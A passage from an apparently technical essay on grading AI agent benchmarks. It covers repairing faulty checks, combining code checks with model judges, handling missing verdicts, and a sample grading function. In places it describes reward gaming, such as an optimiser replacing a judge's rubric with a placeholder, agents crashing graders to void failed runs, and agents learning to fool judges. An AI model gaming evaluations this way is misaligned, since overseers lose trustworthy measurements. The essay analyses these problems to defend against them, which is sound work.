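gives the check a new version number and regrades every stored run. Any other agent that wrote "closed" gains from the correction too. In Run B, the judge may argue that the customer turned out to be genuine, but the policy requires verification before payment and the record shows that the payment came first. The fail stands.

The reviewer shouldn't be able to excuse Run B as a special case, however persuasive the circumstances. If the company decides that small refunds don't need prior verification, it can change the policy and the check for future runs. The agents it has already tested were working under the old policy, and those that obeyed it shouldn't lose their advantage over those that didn't.

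The maintainer should test a repaired check before using it. Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution that passes every grader, which proves that the task is possible. A reference solution alone would not have exposed the `get_annotation` problem, because the original programmer's solution contains the function and passes. Finding such a fault takes a second correct solution from someone who hasn't seen the first. The maintainer should also try the check on several runs that are known to be bad, because a more lenient check can pass them. For example, a check that accepts any status would pass Run D, but it would also pass an agent that left the ticket open.

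Whether stored runs can be regraded depends on the repair. If METR corrected a threshold task by accepting a score equal to the threshold, it could apply the new check to stored runs. If it instead kept the check and told agents to exceed the threshold, it would need new runs, because an agent that stopped at the threshold might have continued under the new instruction.

The benchmark's maintainer should make the final decision, not the developer of a system that would gain from a reversal. Developers are still useful sources of reports because they have a strong reason to study their own models' failed checks. On CORE-Bench, a researcher at Anthropic found the faults, and the benchmark's developers spent three days checking his results before changing Opus 4.5's score. Competing developers should have the same chance to report faults, because otherwise those with the most staff will have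 the most failed checks corrected.

### How Epoch repaired FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. Code grades the answers, so the check is repeatable, but its answer key is faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but said it would publish new scores only after a thorough human review.

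A month later, Epoch AI released a corrected version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the changes affected 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest section, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. The 42% is higher than the proportion the AI-assisted review had flagged, perhaps because the reviewers also corrected less serious errors. Neither the expert mathematicians who wrote and vetted the original problems nor the deterministic grader had prevented the mistakes.

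The release follows most of the procedure above. A model flagged suspected errors, people reviewed them, and the new set has its own version name and a dated list of changes. Epoch also kept the old version available, so anyone can see what an earlier score referred to. The release doesn't fully meet the requirement to regrade every model. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements on another site, says Epoch added new scores for a selection of notable models. Models outside that selection have only their old scores, which aren't comparable with the new ones.

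According to the same summary, scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar. This suggests that the old errors had mostly marked correct answers wrong or made problems impossible to solve, and that they had affected the models to a similar degree. The repair therefore mattered more for measuring how much mathematics the models could do than for ranking them.

An earlier, smaller correction involved an error in the question rather than in the answer key. Several models had correctly answered a public sample problem as stated, but failed it because the statement was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch corrected the statement but left those scores unchanged, since the public problems are only for illustration. If the problem had counted towards a model's result, Epoch should have changed those answers to passes or voided the problem.

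### When there are too many tasks to review

People can resolve more failures if they review checks instead of individual runs. The 49 entries on the CORE-Bench leaderboard amount to more than 2,200 graded runs but cover only 45 tasks. If 40 agents all fail a test because their code lacks a function called `get_annotation`, one reviewer can settle all 40 failures by reading one error message and one task description. Software can group the failures by check and error before anyone reads them.

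The reviewers can start with the tasks where false fails are most likely. Anthropic advises that if a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard. The failures alone don't prove that the task is broken, because a model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would also fail all 100 about 5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking at easy tasks that agents consistently fail, because the tasks may be impossible, and at agents that succeed only on difficult tasks, because they may have found a shortcut.

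Model reviewers can narrow the list further, as they did for SWE-bench Pro. Investigator agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each, which led to a count of 200 broken tasks, compared with 249 from the engineers' review. The two reviews often disagreed about the type of fault. Using agents without people would probably have left more faulty tests in place, but it would have been far better than no review.

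For a really large evaluation, people can estimate the effect of the errors from random samples without correcting each run. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 runs pass. Reviewers read 200 of the fails and find that 20 (10%) were wrong, then read 200 of the passes and find that six (3%) were wrong. The corrected success rate is

60% + (40% × 10%) − (60% × 3%) = 62.2%,

with a margin of about two points either way at 95% confidence. This takes 400 reviews instead of 10,000, and it corrects for both kinds of mistake. A fair comparison needs separate samples for each system, because the same check can treat them differently, as METR's thresholds did. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend sampling, with a statement of the uncertainty, when a benchmark's developers can't remove all its flaws.

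This kind of estimate doesn't identify which of the unread fails were wrong, so it doesn't help in training, where each run needs its own reward. The best available option in training is to fix the most common false fails in the code before it begins. A program can treat 45° and π/4 as equal, or accept any ticket status on the company's list, without using a model judge. Developers can either leave the remaining fails in place or accept the risks of a model judge that the agent may learn to fool.

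## How is precedence written into a score?

A team that has decided which grader should prevail has to write that decision into the formula that combines the verdicts into one grade. A poorly chosen formula can easily undo the decision. For example, if a team considers its identity check final but averages it with nine other marks, an agent can fail the check and still pass the run.

In the formulas below, C is the checks' score, J is the judge's score and S is the final score. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and a grader that only passes or fails a run gives 1 or 0.

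### Weighted means

A weighted mean lets each grader's marks make up for the other's:

S = λC + (1 − λ)J,

where λ is the checks' share of the score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, use this formula to grade phone agents that act as personal assistants. Many of the benchmark's 192 tasks depend on the user's habits and tastes, as when the user simply asks for lunch. Code checks facts such as who received a message, and a judge scores matters such as how well the result suits the user. λ is 1 for tasks that code can settle completely and 0 for tasks that depend entirely on meaning. On personalised tasks, the judge's share grows with the proportion of requirements that depend on the user's preferences.

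Suppose λ is 0.3. A run that fails every check but gets full marks from the judge scores 0.7. A run that passes every check but gets only 0.5 from the judge scores 0.65, so the run with the failed checks ranks higher.

KnowU-Bench also reports a success rate, which counts only runs that score above 0.99. A run that fails every check could reach that score only if λ were below 0.01, so a high judge score can hardly ever make it a success. But the judge's score can still keep a run that passes every check from counting as a success. With λ at 0.5, a judge score of 0.95 gives such a run a total of 0.975, which is below the threshold.

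Average score and success rate can rank models differently. On the harder personalised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a higher average score than Seed 2.0 Pro (0.75 against 0.57) but a lower success rate (20.9% against 27.9%). The published scores don't separate the checks' part from the judge's, so readers can't tell how often a high mark from the judge offset a failed check.

Four experts also rated 26 of the runs, and the mixed score came closer to their average rating than the coded rules alone did. This is a good reason to include a judge on such tasks. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the mean with other ways of combining the same two graders, so the result doesn't show that averaging is best.

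A team that uses a weighted mean can work out who has a veto from the weights and the pass mark. If a run passes when S is at least θ, full marks from the judge can rescue a run that fails every check whenever

1 − λ ≥ θ.

With a pass mark of 0.8, a run that fails every check cannot pass if the checks together carry more than 0.2 of the weight. Failing a single check, however, may not be enough to fail the run. If ten checks share half of the weight equally, each carries 0.05, so a run can fail four of them, including the identity check, and still reach 0.8.

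### Conjunctions and gates

A conjunction gives every grader a veto and none of them the power to rescue a run. In CXBench, the customer-service benchmark, a run succeeds only if

outcome ∧ rules ∧ judge = 1.

The first two verdicts come from code. The judge's part is itself a conjunction of separate findings, one for each requirement. The judge also gives an overall verdict, but Yu and colleagues count its whole part as a fail if any finding is a fail, however minor the breach. A judge that reports a missing notice therefore can't pass the run, even if everything else went well.

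Failing a run for any unmet requirement prevents a lenient overall impression from hiding a specific fault. But it also gives every requirement the same power, so a wrong finding about a minor requirement fails the run just as a correct finding about a misleading promise does.

A conjunction says nothing about which of two passing runs is better. A gate followed by a quality score does:

S = G × J,

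where G is 1 if the run passes every gate and 0 otherwise. The judge can lower the score of a run that passes the gates, but it can't raise a zero. The machining task in *Agents' Last Exam*, where a collision scores zero, has the same structure, except that code also measures the quality.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes a closely related design that combines coded gates with a model judge, but to let an agent check its own work as it goes rather than to produce a benchmark score. At each level of the task, a coded gate runs first, and an optional judge examines only what the gate has passed. If the work keeps failing, the agent stops and reports the level at which it was rejected. In a pilot of 47 runs on five questions, the gates produced eight of the nine corrections without any calls to a model. The pilot is far too small to show how much judges add in general.

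Running the gates first saves money because the judge doesn't evaluate runs that have already failed, but it also leaves useful evidence uncollected. In Run D of the refund example, the state check rejects the valid status "closed". Unless the judge also evaluates that run, nobody finds out that the judge's verdict would contradict the check's. A team can avoid this by sending a random sample of failed runs to the judge, without changing those runs' scores.

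A gate doesn't have to reduce the score to zero. Wahi proposes a code-quality judge with fixed ceilings:

S = min(J, ceiling).

A confirmed memory leak, for example, would limit the robustness score to 2 out of 5, however good the rest of the code is. A model would still decide whether the leak exists, but not how much it matters. The design, which Wahi has not tested, addresses one of the mistakes described earlier, when a judge gave leaking code a 4.

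### The lower of two scores

WeaveBench, which tests agents on desktop work, combines a zero for cheating with a minimum. Let P be the average of eight marks for matters such as tool use and following instructions, and let D be the mark for the files the agent delivered. Then

S = 0 if the judge reports a forbidden shortcut, and otherwise S = min(P, D).

A run passes if S is at least 0.8. Li and colleagues chose the minimum so that good marks elsewhere couldn't make up for poor deliverables. If P is 0.95 and D is 0.4, the mean is 0.675 but the minimum is 0.4. Scoring shortcuts as zero stops an agent from earning partial credit with faked evidence.

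However, P is still an average. An agent that gets zero on one of P's eight parts, such as following instructions, and full marks on the other seven has a P of 0.875, so it can pass if its deliverables are good. A designer who wants to prevent this has to take the minimum of all eight parts or make the important ones gates.

The same judge also supplies every number in the formula and decides whether to report a shortcut, so the rule gives code no precedence over the judge. It only prevents some of the judge's high marks from offsetting its low ones.

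The pass mark matters as much as the minimum. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average score on WeaveBench, 0.466 and 0.465, but GPT-5.5 passed 38 of the 114 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 26. A customer who needs finished work would care about the number of tasks passed, while a developer looking for signs of progress might prefer the average score.

### Two results side by side

A team can also keep the two results separate. *AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of carrying a plan for a software update from one model session to the next. Code checked each run, which passed only if every critical element was right. Code also gave each run up to 100 diagnostic points, which did not affect whether it passed.

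The system the paper is named after passed 28 of its 30 runs. The two failures scored 90 and 85 points because the agent chose the right changes but put them in the wrong order. Both would have passed if the pass mark had been 80 points, but the points show only how serious a failure was and do not change the verdict. Three failures under other methods scored only 15 because the agent lost the plan after the first stage.

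They can also direct reviewers to possible false fails. The run with 90 points failed because its order wasn't the "canonical" one the scorer required. If its order still respected every dependency between changes, and the instructions hadn't specified the canonical order, the run belongs with Run D.

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't pay the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and the results should show it. Reporting partial credit separately from the pass/fail result can show this without making it easier to pass. The second result can also be a model judge's score, although AstronOS used no model judge. But anyone who ranks agents has to choose which result to sort by, and that gives one grader precedence.

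### Letting the judge read the checks

An open-source tool called personal_agent_eval gives the judge the final decision. According to its documentation page, *Hybrid Evaluation*, the judge receives the results of the deterministic checks along with the other evidence and then sets the final score. In symbols,

S = J(run, C).

The checks can influence the judge, but they can't limit its score. This holds even for requirements the user lists as "hard expectations", which are included in the judge's instructions. The tool also reports "final" scores for separate aspects of the run, such as efficiency. These repeat the judge's scores, and the checks' results appear beside them.

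The best argument for this arrangement is that a judge can recognise when a failed check is mistaken, as in Run D, but the documentation doesn't report how often judges do so correctly. The documentation makes clear who decides, but a user who reads only the configuration file might reasonably assume that failing a hard expectation fails the run.

### The four refund runs under each rule

The four runs show how each rule treats the same verdicts. In Run B, the agent pays before verifying the customer, so the policy check fails. In Run C, the agent makes a false promise, which only the judge detects. In this example, the judge gives full marks to Runs A, B and D and 0.2 to Run C. A run needs 0.7 to pass unless the table gives a different threshold.

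The weighted mean gives each of the two checks a weight of 0.25 and the judge a weight of 0.5. The minimum rule gives zero if the policy check fails and otherwise takes the lower of the state check's score and the judge's. Under separate reporting, the checks alone determine whether the agent passes. The last row assumes that seeing the failed checks doesn't change the judge's score.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Errs on |
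|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grade | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | |
| Weighted mean, pass mark 0.7 | 1.00, pass | 0.75, pass | 0.60, fail | 0.75, pass | B |
| Weighted mean, pass mark 0.8 | 1.00, pass | 0.75, fail | 0.60, fail | 0.75, fail | D |
| Conjunction | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | D |
| Gate, then quality | 1.00, pass | 0, fail | 0.20, fail | 0, fail | D |
| Minimum with zeroing | 1.00, pass | 0, fail | 0.20, fail | 0, fail | D |
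| Separate reporting | Pass, quality 1.00 | Fail, quality 1.00 | Pass, quality 0.20 | Fail, quality 1.00 | C and D |
| Judge sets the score | 1.00, pass | 1.00, pass | 0.20, fail | 1.00, pass | B |

Every rule produces at least one wrong verdict. Raising the pass mark of the weighted mean corrects the verdict on Run B but makes the verdict on Run D wrong, because both runs fail one check of equal weight. Separate reporting produces the most wrong verdicts, but they are easy to find because a reader can see a pass next to a quality score of 0.20.

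Unequal weights can grade all four runs correctly. If the policy check has a weight of 0.4, the state check 0.1 and the judge 0.5, Runs B and C each score 0.6 and Run D scores 0.9. Run D scores high because failing the state check lowers its score by only 0.1. An agent that verifies the customer but falsely claims to have paid the refund would also fail the state check, and it would also score 0.9 if the judge accepted the claim.

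It would be better to split the state check into one check for the $60 refund and another for the ticket's status. The refund check can then be a gate, while a person reviews disputes about the status. No choice of weights can treat the money and the wording differently while a single verdict covers both.

### What strict conjunction costs

Small error rates add up when a run has to pass every check, as the earlier example of seven checks showed. With ten independent checks that each wrongly fail 2% of good runs, the share of good runs that fail at least one is

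1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

An agent that really succeeds on 80% of its runs would then score about 65%, assuming no bad run passes. With twenty such checks, 33% of good runs would fail.

The loss is smaller if the checks' errors tend to fall on the same runs. With ten checks, it could be as low as 2% if they all wrongly failed the same runs, or as high as 20% if no two wrongly failed the same run. The figure for independent errors is close to the top of that range, so a team should measure the combined rate on human-approved runs rather than calculate it.

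When a run must pass every check and the judge, the judge can reject more good runs than all the checks do. CXBench's judge passed 85.2% of the runs that an expert considered good. If it were added to the ten checks and errors were independent, only about 70% of good runs would pass everything.

One remedy is to allow a single failed check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 2% of good runs, about 18% of good runs fail at least one check, but only about 1.6% fail two or more. However, the allowance also excuses real breaches, so an agent could skip the identity check on every run and still pass. A team should therefore limit the allowance to minor requirements, such as the wording of a ticket note.

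Making individual checks more reliable is safer. To keep the combined loss below 5%, each of ten independent checks could fail at most about 0.5% of good runs. A test of whether one tool call came before another might be that reliable, but an exact match against a sentence almost certainly wouldn't be.

Adding a check helps only when it catches faults that the others miss. If an agent's only mistake is a refund that is too large, a check of the amount will find it. Nine unrelated checks won't, and each will still wrongly fail some good runs. Asking which bad runs would pass without a proposed gate therefore helps show whether it is worth adding.

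### PROCTOR's rule for accepting an edit

PROCTOR, the system that rewrites agents' prompts, applies precedence to changes instead of runs. As described earlier, it applies an edit only if the mechanical checks and the Teacher, a model judge, both pass it. It then runs the test cases again and keeps the edit only if

R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt),

where R is the pass rate on the training cases.

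The mechanical checks enforce four rules:

- An edit may add at most one example.
- It may normally change at most two instructions, or five if an earlier step has found that the prompt needs restructuring.
- It may not tell the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services.
- Software must still be able to read the edited prompt, and the required output format must stay the same.

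The order also saves money. The mechanical checks cost almost nothing, while the Teacher uses about 10,000 tokens and a full rerun can use tens of millions. An edit that fails a check goes back for revision before the Teacher reads it. After three rejected attempts, PROCTOR restores the last good prompt.

Wahi reports 13 rejections and reversions in roughly 50 rounds of editing.

| Reason | Number |
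|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible test case | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

Wahi credits all 13 to deterministic gates, but by his own account, the automated selection step chose the broken prompt in the placeholder case, and only a human audit caught it.

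The log also contains no direct evidence that mechanical checks correct the Teacher, because the Teacher never received the five edits that requested file access or added too many examples. But the rerun reversed six edits that the Teacher had approved. The log therefore supports measuring an edit's effect more strongly than it supports ranking the checks above the judge. In the one run whose cost Wahi reports in full, no guardrail rejected anything.

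The second condition also has a weakness, because it compares only totals. An edit that fixes three cases and breaks three others leaves the pass rate unchanged, so PROCTOR keeps it. If one of the broken cases tests whether the agent verifies customers before paying them, the new prompt is worse in a way that the total doesn't show. PROCTOR could prevent this by also rejecting any edit that makes a case break a hard invariant it previously met.

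Retries can also weaken the Teacher's veto. The model that writes the edits retains the Teacher's objections between attempts, so by the third attempt it may have improved the edit or only learned how to get the Teacher's approval. PROCTOR records the number of retries, so a reviewer could check whether edits approved on the third attempt do worse in the rerun.

### When a grader gives no verdict

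The formulas so far require every grader to return a score. But a database may be unavailable, a judge may time out, or a program may be unable to read the output. The scoring rule must specify how to handle these cases, and a bad choice can override every other grader.

An early prototype was tuning a judge that scored code from 1 to 5 when its optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained none of the required ratings, and the program that read its answers entered a 3 for each missing rating. The average distance from the human scores then fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the placeholder prompt.

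The improvement came from arithmetic alone. Suppose people give three pieces of code scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33, but scoring everything 3 gives an average error of only 0.67. The constant score has a lower error because it is near the middle of the human scores, even though it can't show which code is better.

In another case, an edit to an agent's prompt asked for a list of findings instead of the single structured record that the scoring program expected. The agent complied and its classifications were correct, but the program crashed. Depending on the surrounding software, the crash either stopped the evaluation or gave the prompt a pass rate of 0%, which caused PROCTOR to discard a good edit. PROCTOR's fourth mechanical check now looks for format changes before the test cases run.

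In the first case an unreadable answer raised the score, and in the second it reduced the score to zero. Both programs lacked a separate value for "no verdict". Once that value exists, the designer can choose between three ways of handling it:

- Fail-open counts a missing verdict as a pass.
- Fail-closed counts it as a fail.
- Void counts it as neither, and excludes the run from the score until somebody has repaired the grader or repeated the run.

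Failing closed is right when a pass allows something risky, such as releasing an agent or applying an edit. It is also right when the system under test caused the problem by breaking a stated requirement. If the instructions require a file in a certain format and the agent doesn't produce one, the check has nothing to read, but the agent has still failed. The placeholder prompt should have failed for the same reason.

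Fail-closed systems also refuse good work. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a strict gate on requirements that agents pass to one another. The gate blocked every unsafe decision caused by a planted instruction, but it also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of harmless requests on three models.

A run should be marked void when the fault lies outside the agent. Nie and colleagues discarded three attempts that failed because the model's provider had run out of capacity, and repeated them under the same conditions. They still counted a run as a failure if it finished and then failed the scorer. The run in which the agent returned a list should also have been marked void, because the agent had followed its instructions. The same applies to the photo-editing run in *OpenComputer*, which lost marks because the verifier searched the wrong database file.

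If crashed runs are marked void, an agent can raise its success rate by crashing the grader on tasks it would fail. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and produces output that crashes the grader on 20 of the other 40. Its success rate is 60% if the crashed runs count as fails, but 75% (60 of 80) if they are void. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of void runs for each system and investigate any system with far more than the others.

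Failing open is rarely right for a check that affects the grade. It makes sense for an optional extra, such as a judge that comments on tone. If that judge times out, the run can keep its pass, with a note that the tone was not assessed.

Software can fail open without anyone choosing it. When a check crashes, personal_agent_eval produces a warning and leaves that check out of the checks' average. If one of two checks passes and the other crashes, the average is 10, the same as if both had passed. The final score across repeated runs is likewise the mean of the available scores, so it will be too high if the judge times out mainly on long, confused runs.

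Model judges also need a way to give no verdict. Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a pass or a fail. The case should then go to a person or to a judge with more information.

### A scoring rule in code

The following function combines these choices. A run that violates a hard invariant always fails. The judge can fail a run that passes the checks, but it can never turn a fail into a pass. `ERROR` means that a grader returned no verdict.

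```
def grade(run):
    results = {c: c.check(run) for c in gates + checks}  # PASS, FAIL or ERROR
    for c in results:
        if results[c] == ERROR and broke_stated_format(run, c):
            results[c] = FAIL
    if any(results[g] == FAIL for g in gates):
        return FAIL
    if ERROR in results.values():
        log(run, "void: check error", results)
        return VOID
    verdict, evidence = judge(run)       # the judge does not see the results
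    failed = [c for c in checks if results[c] == FAIL]
    if failed:
        if verdict == PASS:
            log(run, "judge disputes check", failed, evidence)
        return FAIL
    if verdict == FAIL and evidence_exists(run, evidence):
        log(run, "judge overrides checks", evidence)
        return FAIL
    if verdict == PASS:
        return PASS
    log(run, "void: no usable verdict", verdict, evidence)
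    return VOID
```

The order of the steps matters because a failed gate settles the grade even if another check has crashed. Repairing the crashed check couldn't make the run acceptable, so a crash matters only when no gate has failed. The function also hides the checks' results from the judge to prevent the deference described earlier.

For the refund example, the policy check and the test for a $60 payment are gates, while the test of the ticket's status is an ordinary check. Run A passes. Run B fails at the policy gate and is not sent to the judge. Run C fails because the judge can quote both the false promise and the policy. Run D also fails at first, but the log records the judge's disagreement with the status check, and that disagreement can start the repair procedure described earlier.

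The hardest function to write is `broke_stated_format`, because it has to compare the agent's output with the format in the agent's instructions, rather than with the format the scoring program accepts. Otherwise an agent that correctly returns a list will fail when the scoring program expects something else and crashes. If the instructions don't make clear whether the output's format is allowed, the run should be void until a person has looked at it.

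The other helper, `evidence_exists`, confirms only that the judge's quotations appear in the transcript. If the judge reports that a notice is missing, it has nothing to quote, so `grade` returns a void result and a person has to read the conversation.

A reviewer can use the log to see how the precedence rule works in practice. If one check accounts for most of the disputes, the reviewer can start there and find out whether the check or the judge is usually wrong. The void entries are worth checking just as carefully. In the AstronOS experiment, the internal archive lists three discarded attempts, but the shorter public record lists only two.

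A team should also store each grader's verdict separately from the final grade. If it later decides to make a check a gate, or to remove the judge's veto, it can recalculate every old score under the new rule without running the agents again. This works fully only if the judge also grades the runs that fail at a gate, which the function above skips to save money.
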